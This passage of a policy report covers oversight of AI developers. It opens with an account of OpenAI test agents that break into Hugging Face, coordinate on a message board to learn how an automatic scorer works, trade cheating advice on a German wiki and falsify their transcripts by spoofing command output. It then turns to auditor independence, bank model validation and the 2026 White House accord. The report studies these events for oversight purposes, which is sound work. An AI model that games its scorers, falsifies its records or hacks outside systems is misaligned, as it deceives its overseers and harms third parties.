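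OpenAI turned the safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. This was a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, since the filter would lower the agents' scores. But a monitor that only reads the sessions does not affect the scores, so the test did not justify leaving them unread. OpenAI says this gap arose because it had concentrated on coding agents rather than research work. The coverage figure it published in March therefore did not include tests like these.

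The estimate of a day's warning is probably too favourable. OpenAI improved its monitors at recognising this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would perform on an unfamiliar one. An alert would also have helped only if someone acted on it. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the message board and let the test continue.

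OpenAI now expects people who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring coverage, and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. How much this helps will depend on what future models write in their chain of thought. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's tests of its newer Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought could reveal about misbehaviour.

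### The terms of the outside inquiry

OpenAI was under pressure to explain itself within days of announcing its role, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July. It asked METR and Redwood for an independent analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and they agreed terms on 29 July:

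| | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, and the contents of the main message board |
| Interviews | In-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later |
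| Questions | Seven about the agents and their behaviour, including one that OpenAI added |
| Publication | METR published its own report, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The agreement excluded the events of May and early June, the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July, how good OpenAI's safeguards were, and whether it responded adequately. The investigators could not question the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems for it.

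OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a single two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the break-in. Agents chosen this way are likely to be attackers, so the investigators could not use them to estimate what share of all the agents had joined in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. From this larger set, they established that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began had quickly joined the attack.

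OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they aimed to make a false solution look genuine. If the investigators are right, protecting the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

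OpenAI removed some details about the research model's training from the public report and limited it to 30 direct quotations from chains of thought. The investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the public report noted it.

### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. The agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials of this method. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a human reader.

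The true number is probably higher. The investigators used an automated search to find the false entries but later came across several transcripts it had missed, and a more skilful falsification might leave no trace.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, yet the investigators found altered outputs in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators address this. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the terms of their inquiry did not cover checking its claims.

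An agent's transcript is therefore not enough to establish what the agent did. A monitor also needs records that the agent cannot alter, or several separate records that it would have to alter consistently. The investigators could compare the transcripts with the message board. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their set of transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many of the transcripts were incomplete, so the set captured only a little over 90% of what the agents had done there.

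Hugging Face had further evidence that did not come from OpenAI. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs the agents had left on an outside server and matched them with its own platform's logs. Falsifying a transcript at OpenAI would not have changed these records.

The agents' chains of thought were also useful because the agents showed no interest in altering them and often discussed the tampering openly.

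### Using a participant in the attack to analyse it

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not have read everything themselves. One person working full-time at a normal reading speed would need about 65 years to read 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

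This made the investigators' work much faster but less technically independent. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the action. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they doubted that they would have noticed if it had been.

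Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from another developer that it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face did not yet know who the attackers were, but this model had no connection to them.

### The dispute over independence

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. His complaint about time is fair, but the comparison to destroyed wreckage is less fair because OpenAI says it preserved the storage of the service that failed in July and locked the research model away instead of deleting it. Still, the investigators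 could not use the model, and almost all their transcripts dated from after the rebuild.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that groups such as METR depend for access on the companies they investigate, and so have to consider how much scrutiny a company will tolerate. He wanted dozens of people with no such relationship to have as much time and access as they needed.

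METR concedes much of this. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for involving them during its own investigation and answering their questions openly.

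In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that METR should have asked OpenAI to extend the period under study and resigned publicly if OpenAI refused. The agents had already begun to coordinate before that period, so the records could not show how the coordination started. Another reader replied that the root causes were outside the agreed scope, as the report states.

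If the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts, probably without the finding about falsified transcripts. But investigators who depend on a company's consent have almost no leverage except the threat to leave. That leverage would have been greatest before 29 July, when OpenAI still needed someone to agree to its terms.

The inquiry was weakest on managerial independence, judged by the IEEE standard. OpenAI chose the period and could remove unpublished facts from the report, and the questions needed its agreement. Financial independence was better because METR took no fee, though METR again relied on free use of OpenAI's models.

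### Proposals for investigating the next incident

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for such inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the plan. Companies would systematically record incidents in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions. Outside investigators would then examine the most serious incidents in depth, including the "motives" behind the agents' behaviour.

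The OpenAI inquiry left out three of the questions in that proposal:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it.

On the last question, OpenAI itself found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. This may be the most useful finding for preventing a repeat, but the outside investigators did not check it.

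In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, to swap advice on cheating in tests. According to Nolan, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers who studied the site, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents over roughly two months. They did not need OpenAI's consent because anyone can read the wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report. Unnamed employees said that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

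In a piece reported by Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, call for a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and could bring in groups such as METR. They write that, as far as they know, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face is an exception, but it could reconstruct only what the agents did outside OpenAI, not why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. Fifteen state attorneys general have told OpenAI to keep its records, but Arnold and Llerena argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

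Companies may object that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. In *After OpenAI's bots went rogue watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that investigators already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Inspectors can see a secret without having the right to publish it, so confidentiality is a better argument for redacting their report than for restricting what they may examine.

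A federal body would also have to hear about incidents in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that even Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach. The body would also need a lot of computing power. METR's team used about $400,000 worth in six days, and OpenAI had to raise the team's usage limit tenfold so it could process the transcripts fast enough. If investigators had to borrow that capacity from the company they were investigating, they would still depend on its goodwill, even if they had the power to demand documents.

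## Pollution auditors and bank model validators

METR's investigators acknowledged that their dependence on OpenAI affected how they wrote their report. It is hard to tell how much such dependence usually changes an AI auditor's findings, because AI auditing is young and no controlled study has compared different terms for hiring and paying auditors. Pollution control and banking offer better evidence. In India, economists randomly assigned factories to two ways of hiring and paying auditors, then measured the pollution again to check the auditors' reports. In the United States, supervisors have advised banks since 2011 on how to organise the people who check their models. A $6 billion trading loss in 2012 shows what can happen when a bank follows that advice only in form.

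### How factories in Gujarat bought clean reports

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. AI companies will likewise hire their own auditors under the 2026 White House accord.

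*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards the system had on paper. An audit firm could not examine the same factory more than three years in a row. Its teams had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing false reports.

However, factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Factories under the usual arrangement paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

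### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, 240 factories kept the usual arrangement and 233 got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
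- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A one-in-five chance of a repeat visit is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If each factory independently had that chance, an auditor who falsified results at ten factories would have an 89% chance of at least one repeat visit (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

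Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the usual arrangement, without warning their auditors. The researchers then had ground truth for both groups:

| Readings within the legal limit (approximate) | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

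Under the usual arrangement, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that by roughly 80%.

The false readings tended to be just below the limit. For particles in chimney gases, 73% of the usual auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors apparently wanted results that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Under the new arrangement, 39% of the auditors' readings were in this range, compared with 14% of the repeat readings, so some auditors were probably still making up numbers.

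Of the 34 audit firms working in 2010, 15 had factories under both arrangements, so the researchers could compare each firm's reports under the two. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the factory had not chosen or paid them. This difference can't be explained simply by the new terms attracting more honest firms. If AI auditors respond to incentives in the same way, a developer's choice of a reputable firm offers limited reassurance.

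### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

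The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in under 10% of cases. When they found pollution more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. Honest reports seem to have changed what factories did only where the owners expected the regulator to act on them. New York's hiring law has no comparable enforcement, since it doesn't require an employer with a poor impact ratio to do anything about it.

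### Which change deserves the credit

The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package, but not how much each contributed, because every factory in the new group got all four.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Random assignment stops factories from choosing a lenient auditor, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs will still skimp on testing. If nobody checked their work, auditors could pocket a higher fee or return some of it to the factory. Repeat visits alone would deter auditors only weakly while factories could still reward those known for leniency.

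The evidence about individual changes is weaker. The bonuses began a year after the other changes, and reported pollution in the new group then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. The bonuses probably made reports more accurate, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses began, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently had a repeat visit elsewhere reported more accurately at factories under the usual arrangement.

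The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if the people making the repeat visits began to collude with the auditors.

In August 2025, India adopted one of the four changes nationally. Its Environment Audit Rules assign registered auditors at random and let them enter sites and take samples, according to TaxTMI, an Indian legal information service. The Gujarat experiment does not show whether random assignment works without the other three changes. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

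New York could copy the whole package for its hiring law. The city could choose auditors by lot, pay them from a levy on employers, and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the original records. The package would be harder to apply to chatbots. Two competent teams measuring the same wastewater should get similar results, but the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI often disagreed. Where experts can reasonably disagree, a bonus for matching the second auditor could reward the first for guessing that auditor's opinion.

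### What US supervisors asked of banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervise banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, often called SR 11-7. It covers the risks from models that are wrong and from sound models that people misuse. Under the guidance, someone other than a model's developers should examine its design before the bank uses it. Two further kinds of check continue for as long as the bank uses the model.

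Ongoing monitoring tests whether the model still works as markets, products and customers change. Staff check that the data are accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also compare the model's results with those of other models and track how often employees override it. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision. A hospital could count dismissed sepsis alarms in the same way.

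Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what later happened. It is narrower than what this report calls outcome monitoring. It can show a bank whether its borrowers repaid as predicted, but not what happened to the people it turned down or whether they would have repaid.

The best-known example concerns value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If a portfolio's 95% VaR is $100 million, it should lose more than that on only about one trading day in 20. Staff can test the model by counting the days on which losses exceed its estimate, a form of back-testing. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the correct 95% VaR is 1.645 standard deviations. If a faulty model reports half of this, losses will exceed its estimate on about 21% of days instead of 5%. Over 60 trading days, that is about 12 days instead of 3. Back-testing can therefore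 expose an error this large within a few months if the bank records its losses honestly.

### Effective challenge

The supervisors' guiding principle was "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

To have good incentives, the people who validate a model should generally be people who did not build it, do not use it, and have no stake in whether it passes. Banks can also tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. To be competent, validators need technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. To have influence, they need explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate problems, and a boss with enough standing to get those problems fixed. The supervisors suggested looking for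 cases in which a validator's findings had led the bank to change a model.

The IEEE standard defines independence by how free a checker is from the developer. Effective challenge also requires that the checker knows enough and that someone has to take the findings into account. The OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about the flattering update to GPT-4o knew the product well, but their doubts did not stop the launch.

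The supervisors treated independence as a means to good incentives and wanted to judge it by actions and results. They allowed developers to do some validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically. They wanted a bank's internal auditors to assess whether the validators had the right incentives, skills and standing, and to report to the board. Any auditor who had also done validation work was to stay out of that assessment.

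The supervisors expected less from a model's users. Employees seldom object to a result that benefits them, and may think a model is safe simply because its results look favourable.

### JPMorgan's London Whale

Nine months after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, adopted a model whose results suited its users. In 2012 the office's London traders lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed one of them "the London Whale" because his positions were so large. The bank published its own inquiry in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published another that March.

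In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed the bank over its VaR limit. At the end of the month the unit switched to a new model, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The new model relied on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was.

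The unit had pressed for a quick decision, and the Model Review Group, which was organisationally separate from the developers, had approved the model after only limited back-testing. It did so on the understanding that the unit would make improvements such as automating the data entry, but the unit did not finish them. The reviewers did not use whatever influence they had to hold the model back, and the traders had no reason to complain about a model that brought them back within the limit. On 10 May the bank abandoned the model and raised the unit's published average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

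The traders also valued their own positions each day. Dealers quote a price to buy a contract and a higher price to sell it, and the traders had normally used a price near the midpoint. From late January they increasingly chose prices within that range that made their losses look smaller. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, while one trader's spreadsheet showed losses of $593 million at midpoint prices. A small team in the same unit was supposed to verify the values, but it accepted any price within the dealers' range.

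These values also weakened the back-testing, which compares VaR with actual losses, because the traders helped determine what losses were recorded. A generous price could hide a loss and make the risk model look more accurate. The researchers in Gujarat avoided this problem by having someone else repeat the readings.

### Signals from outside the unit

The best evidence against the traders' values came from the banks on the other side of their trades. These banks valued the same contracts, and each side had to post collateral when it owed money. By mid-April the banks disagreed with JPMorgan over about $690 million of collateral. JPMorgan's own investment bank, which traded some of the same contracts, also valued them less favourably than the London unit did.

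The other banks had their own bias, since a lower value for JPMorgan's positions meant more collateral for them. But their bias was opposite to the traders', and disputes with several banks at once were hard to explain as one rival's opportunism. The banks could also see that the prices looked wrong without access to JPMorgan's models.

The bank also had internal warnings. The unit breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. Another of the bank's risk measures implied that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss, but risk staff in the unit dismissed the figure as unreliable. On 6 April, Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal reported that a JPMorgan trader's positions were large enough to distort the market.

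In May an internal review still accepted the traders' valuations. The bank rejected them in July, after finding evidence that cast doubt on the traders' good faith, and lowered its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. As in OpenAI's sandbox tests, people received warnings well before they stopped the activity that caused them.

JPMorgan had the separate review group that the supervisors recommended, but allowed it to approve a model after little testing and with work still unfinished. The case is evidence that a bank can set up the recommended offices without getting much challenge from them, so it would be unfair to conclude from it that effective challenge doesn't work.

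### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

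The agencies still call for effective challenge, which requires expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made, but they no longer mention pay when describing it. They also state that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises its risk staff. JPMorgan's experience partly supports this, since its separate review group did not stop the faulty model. But an outsider can check an organisation chart much more easily than rigour, so a bank may find it easier to defend weak reviews.

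The 2011 version asked banks to review every model at least once a year, while the new one lets the timing vary. Under the new version, an urgent business need may also justify using a model before validation is complete, if the bank informs the people affected and considers extra controls. This exception is sensible when markets change suddenly, but a unit over its risk limit would also have a reason to claim an urgent need.

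The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, because both are new and changing rapidly. It still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning program that estimates whether a borrower will default. *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) reports that the agencies plan to make a separate request for information on AI model risk.

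The exclusion probably changes less than it seems to, because both versions define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a chatbot's replies are not quantitative estimates. In 2011, however, the supervisors added that methods outside their definition should still face rigorous controls, while the new version leaves each bank to decide which controls are appropriate. A large bank therefore has more detailed advice on checking its loan-default formula than on checking its customer chatbot.

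### When distance costs too much knowledge

The main argument against separating monitors from developers is that separate monitors know too little to find the important faults. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration accepts part of this argument in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), which notes that companies assessing their own AI have better access to relevant material but may be more forgiving than outsiders. *Independent Evaluations* concludes that both internal and independent assessments are necessary, and warns that forcing companies to open their internal assessments to outsiders could make those assessments less rigorous.

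How much a monitor needs to know depends on what it is trying to find out. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could measure wastewater without understanding how a factory made its cloth. The banks trading with JPMorgan could tell that its prices were out of line, but they could not have found the faulty formula in its spreadsheet. A distant monitor can often tell that something is wrong, but finding the cause usually takes someone with access to the system and the skill to understand it. With a coding agent, even noticing a problem may require inside knowledge, because a harmful change to a safeguard can look like routine maintenance.

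Monitors who work close to the people they check may still not know what those people are doing. JPMorgan's valuation team was in the same unit as the traders but missed what the traders' counterparties could see.

Regulators can reduce the loss of knowledge by letting auditors stay longer. If an auditor needs three months to learn a company's systems, learning takes up a quarter of a one-year term but only a twelfth of a three-year term. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year where learning a client's business is expensive. However, longer terms also give auditors more time to grow friendly with the people they examine. Replacing half the team at a time would keep some experience while bringing in people with no loyalty to past findings.

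Monitors also need the original records, because a summary prepared by the people they are checking may leave out something important. Someone on the team has to be able to interpret those records. A company could recruit some of its developers as monitors, as long as they did not review systems they had built. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised in 2011 that a bank that hires outside validators also needs an employee who can understand and evaluate their work.

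Independent pay is harder to arrange for an internal team than for Gujarat's auditors, because the money ultimately comes from the company. The chief executive can at least set the team's budget separately from the product group's and avoid tying bonuses to whether a launch goes ahead. Rewarding accuracy requires checking the work again, as in Gujarat. An AI company could have outsiders re-examine a random sample of the cases its monitors cleared, and base part of the monitors' bonuses on the result.

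Finally, monitors need a way around managers who ignore them. A review by JPMorgan's board found that staff had not raised concerns about the portfolio with the directors in time. A good rule would let the head of monitoring go straight to the board whenever a manager overrules a serious warning, and require the manager to explain the decision there. Sending the board every alert would not help, because directors could not tell the important ones from the 330 limit breaches.

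## Safety teams, auditors and boards under the White House accord and recent laws

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Under the accord, the six American AI companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. They can choose and pay the auditors themselves, the arrangement that led to false pollution reports in Gujarat.

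In the accord's title, "superintelligence" means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The word usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds. On the same day as the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term, but the order left existing legal definitions unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

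The accord followed a series of security incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed cases in which models went beyond their test environments.

### The four commitments

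Apart from the signatures, the accord fills a single page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as their developers intend), during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways.
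2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

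These commitments correspond to different kinds of check, and they secure different kinds of independence:

| Commitment | Kind of check | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Behaviour monitoring | None required |
| Internal team | Configuration checks, and possibly tests of how much the monitoring catches | Some managerial independence, if the team can overrule product managers |
| External auditor | The same checks, done by outsiders | Probably technical; managerial and financial independence depend on the contract |
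| Board committee | Mainly a compliance check, based on other people's reports | Managerial, because the team and auditor can go over the executives' heads |

The first commitment also covers training. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule limited to products on sale could have missed them.

The second and third commitments depend on what it takes to show that a control works "as intended". An auditor could confirm that the monitoring software is switched on for 99% of a company's agents, which one person could do in an afternoon. The auditor could instead plant incidents and count how many reach a human reviewer, which might expose failures that the first check would miss. After either check, the auditor could truthfully claim to have assessed the controls.

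The phrase also doesn't cover mistakes in the design. If a company designs its monitor to detect only hacking, the monitor can work as intended while the model flatters users who are losing touch with reality.

*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the accord as requiring companies to "empower" the internal team. The accord does not require the team to be separate from the people who build the models, or specify any powers, such as stopping a test or delaying a launch. Without such powers, the team could only give warnings, which executives could ignore. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside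 systems.

The board committee is the most useful safeguard against this, since the team can take its concerns there when managers ignore them. At JPMorgan in 2012, staff did not bring their concerns to the directors in time. But directors work for the company, and the accord does not define an "independent" committee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so directors need his support to keep their seats.

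None of the four commitments requires a company to monitor outcomes. A company could fulfil all of them without finding out whether distressed users got help or whether an employer's AI tool rejected qualified applicants. The phrase "areas like" leaves room for such harms, but the areas the accord names are all security threats. Hacking is the closest of these to an outcome, because a break-in itself harms someone outside the company. But the best evidence of a break-in may be in the victim's logs, and the accord gives victims no way to reach the auditor.

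### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. SpaceX, xAI's owner, took xAI's place in the announcement. The dates come from Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

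| What each company promises | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| The appointment of an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a target, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

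The order of the deadlines is awkward for auditors, who may start work a month before the company has minimum standards for them to audit. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have 31 days before the board committee's target date, and the company might adopt its standards only hours before the directors meet. So the first meetings will probably review plans and appointments. That is a reasonable way to begin, but a report of a successful first review in February will show little about how a company's models behave.

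The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses the company's controls. But The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls in one visit, but would need continuing access to live records to monitor the models.

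The published terms leave five practical questions open:

- Who chooses and pays the auditor? A promise to "hire" one suggests that the company does both. No term bars a company from dismissing an auditor who writes a critical report.
- What may the auditor see? The terms do not mention session records, chains of thought, unreleased models or interviews with staff.
- When must the auditor finish? Stan notes that no date applies.
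- What will the public learn? The companies have not promised to publish the audits, or even the terms on which they hire the auditors.
- What happens if a company breaks its promise? The pledges are voluntary and carry no penalty.

Two companies could both meet the deadline for hiring an auditor with very different audits, and outsiders might not know which company had chosen which. One might give its auditor two weeks to read policies and interview managers before writing a confidential memo. The other might give its auditor a year, a random sample of agent sessions, permission to plant test incidents and the right to publish a summary.

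Keeping audits secret would also undermine one of the accord's stated purposes, to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, because an audit that only the company reads gives the public no reason to be more confident. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

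A company that broke its promise by announcing an audit and never arranging it could still be sued or investigated, because US law forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors. But these laws punish false statements, so a company that hired a lenient auditor and honestly announced the appointment would not violate them.

### How deep an audit should go

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal whose rules on auditors' conflicts of interest came up earlier, defines four AI Assurance Levels. They grade how much confidence an audit can justify, which would help people tell a shallow audit from a deep one. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, led the work.

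At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. They get some non-public information but must accept much of what the company tells them without verifying it. Auditors at higher levels see more of the company, stay longer and rely less on its statements. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, and it would be strong enough to support an agreement between countries that do not trust each other. The proposal recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The highest levels depend on methods that researchers have not yet developed.

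On this scale, METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI was probably closest to level 1, because the investigators had little time and relied on OpenAI for records. An audit under the accord could be deeper or much shallower.

A published level would help readers compare audits. Customers could see whether "our auditor found no major problems" followed two weeks of interviews or a year of testing. Companies would also find it harder to present a level 1 audit as proof that they had hidden nothing, since a level 1 auditor cannot rule out that a company hid something.

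The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor investigated, so a company could get a level 3 audit and fail it. Deeper access is also a security risk, because an attacker could steal a model's internals through any outsider who can reach them. The proposal would have audits cover social harms, such as people becoming addicted to AI systems, as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and theft. Even an auditor with complete access to a developer sees only what the developer has, so auditing for social harms would often require evidence from hospitals, employers or users.

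### Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires several kinds of monitoring for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI tools for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. It distinguishes providers, who are roughly the developers, from deployers.

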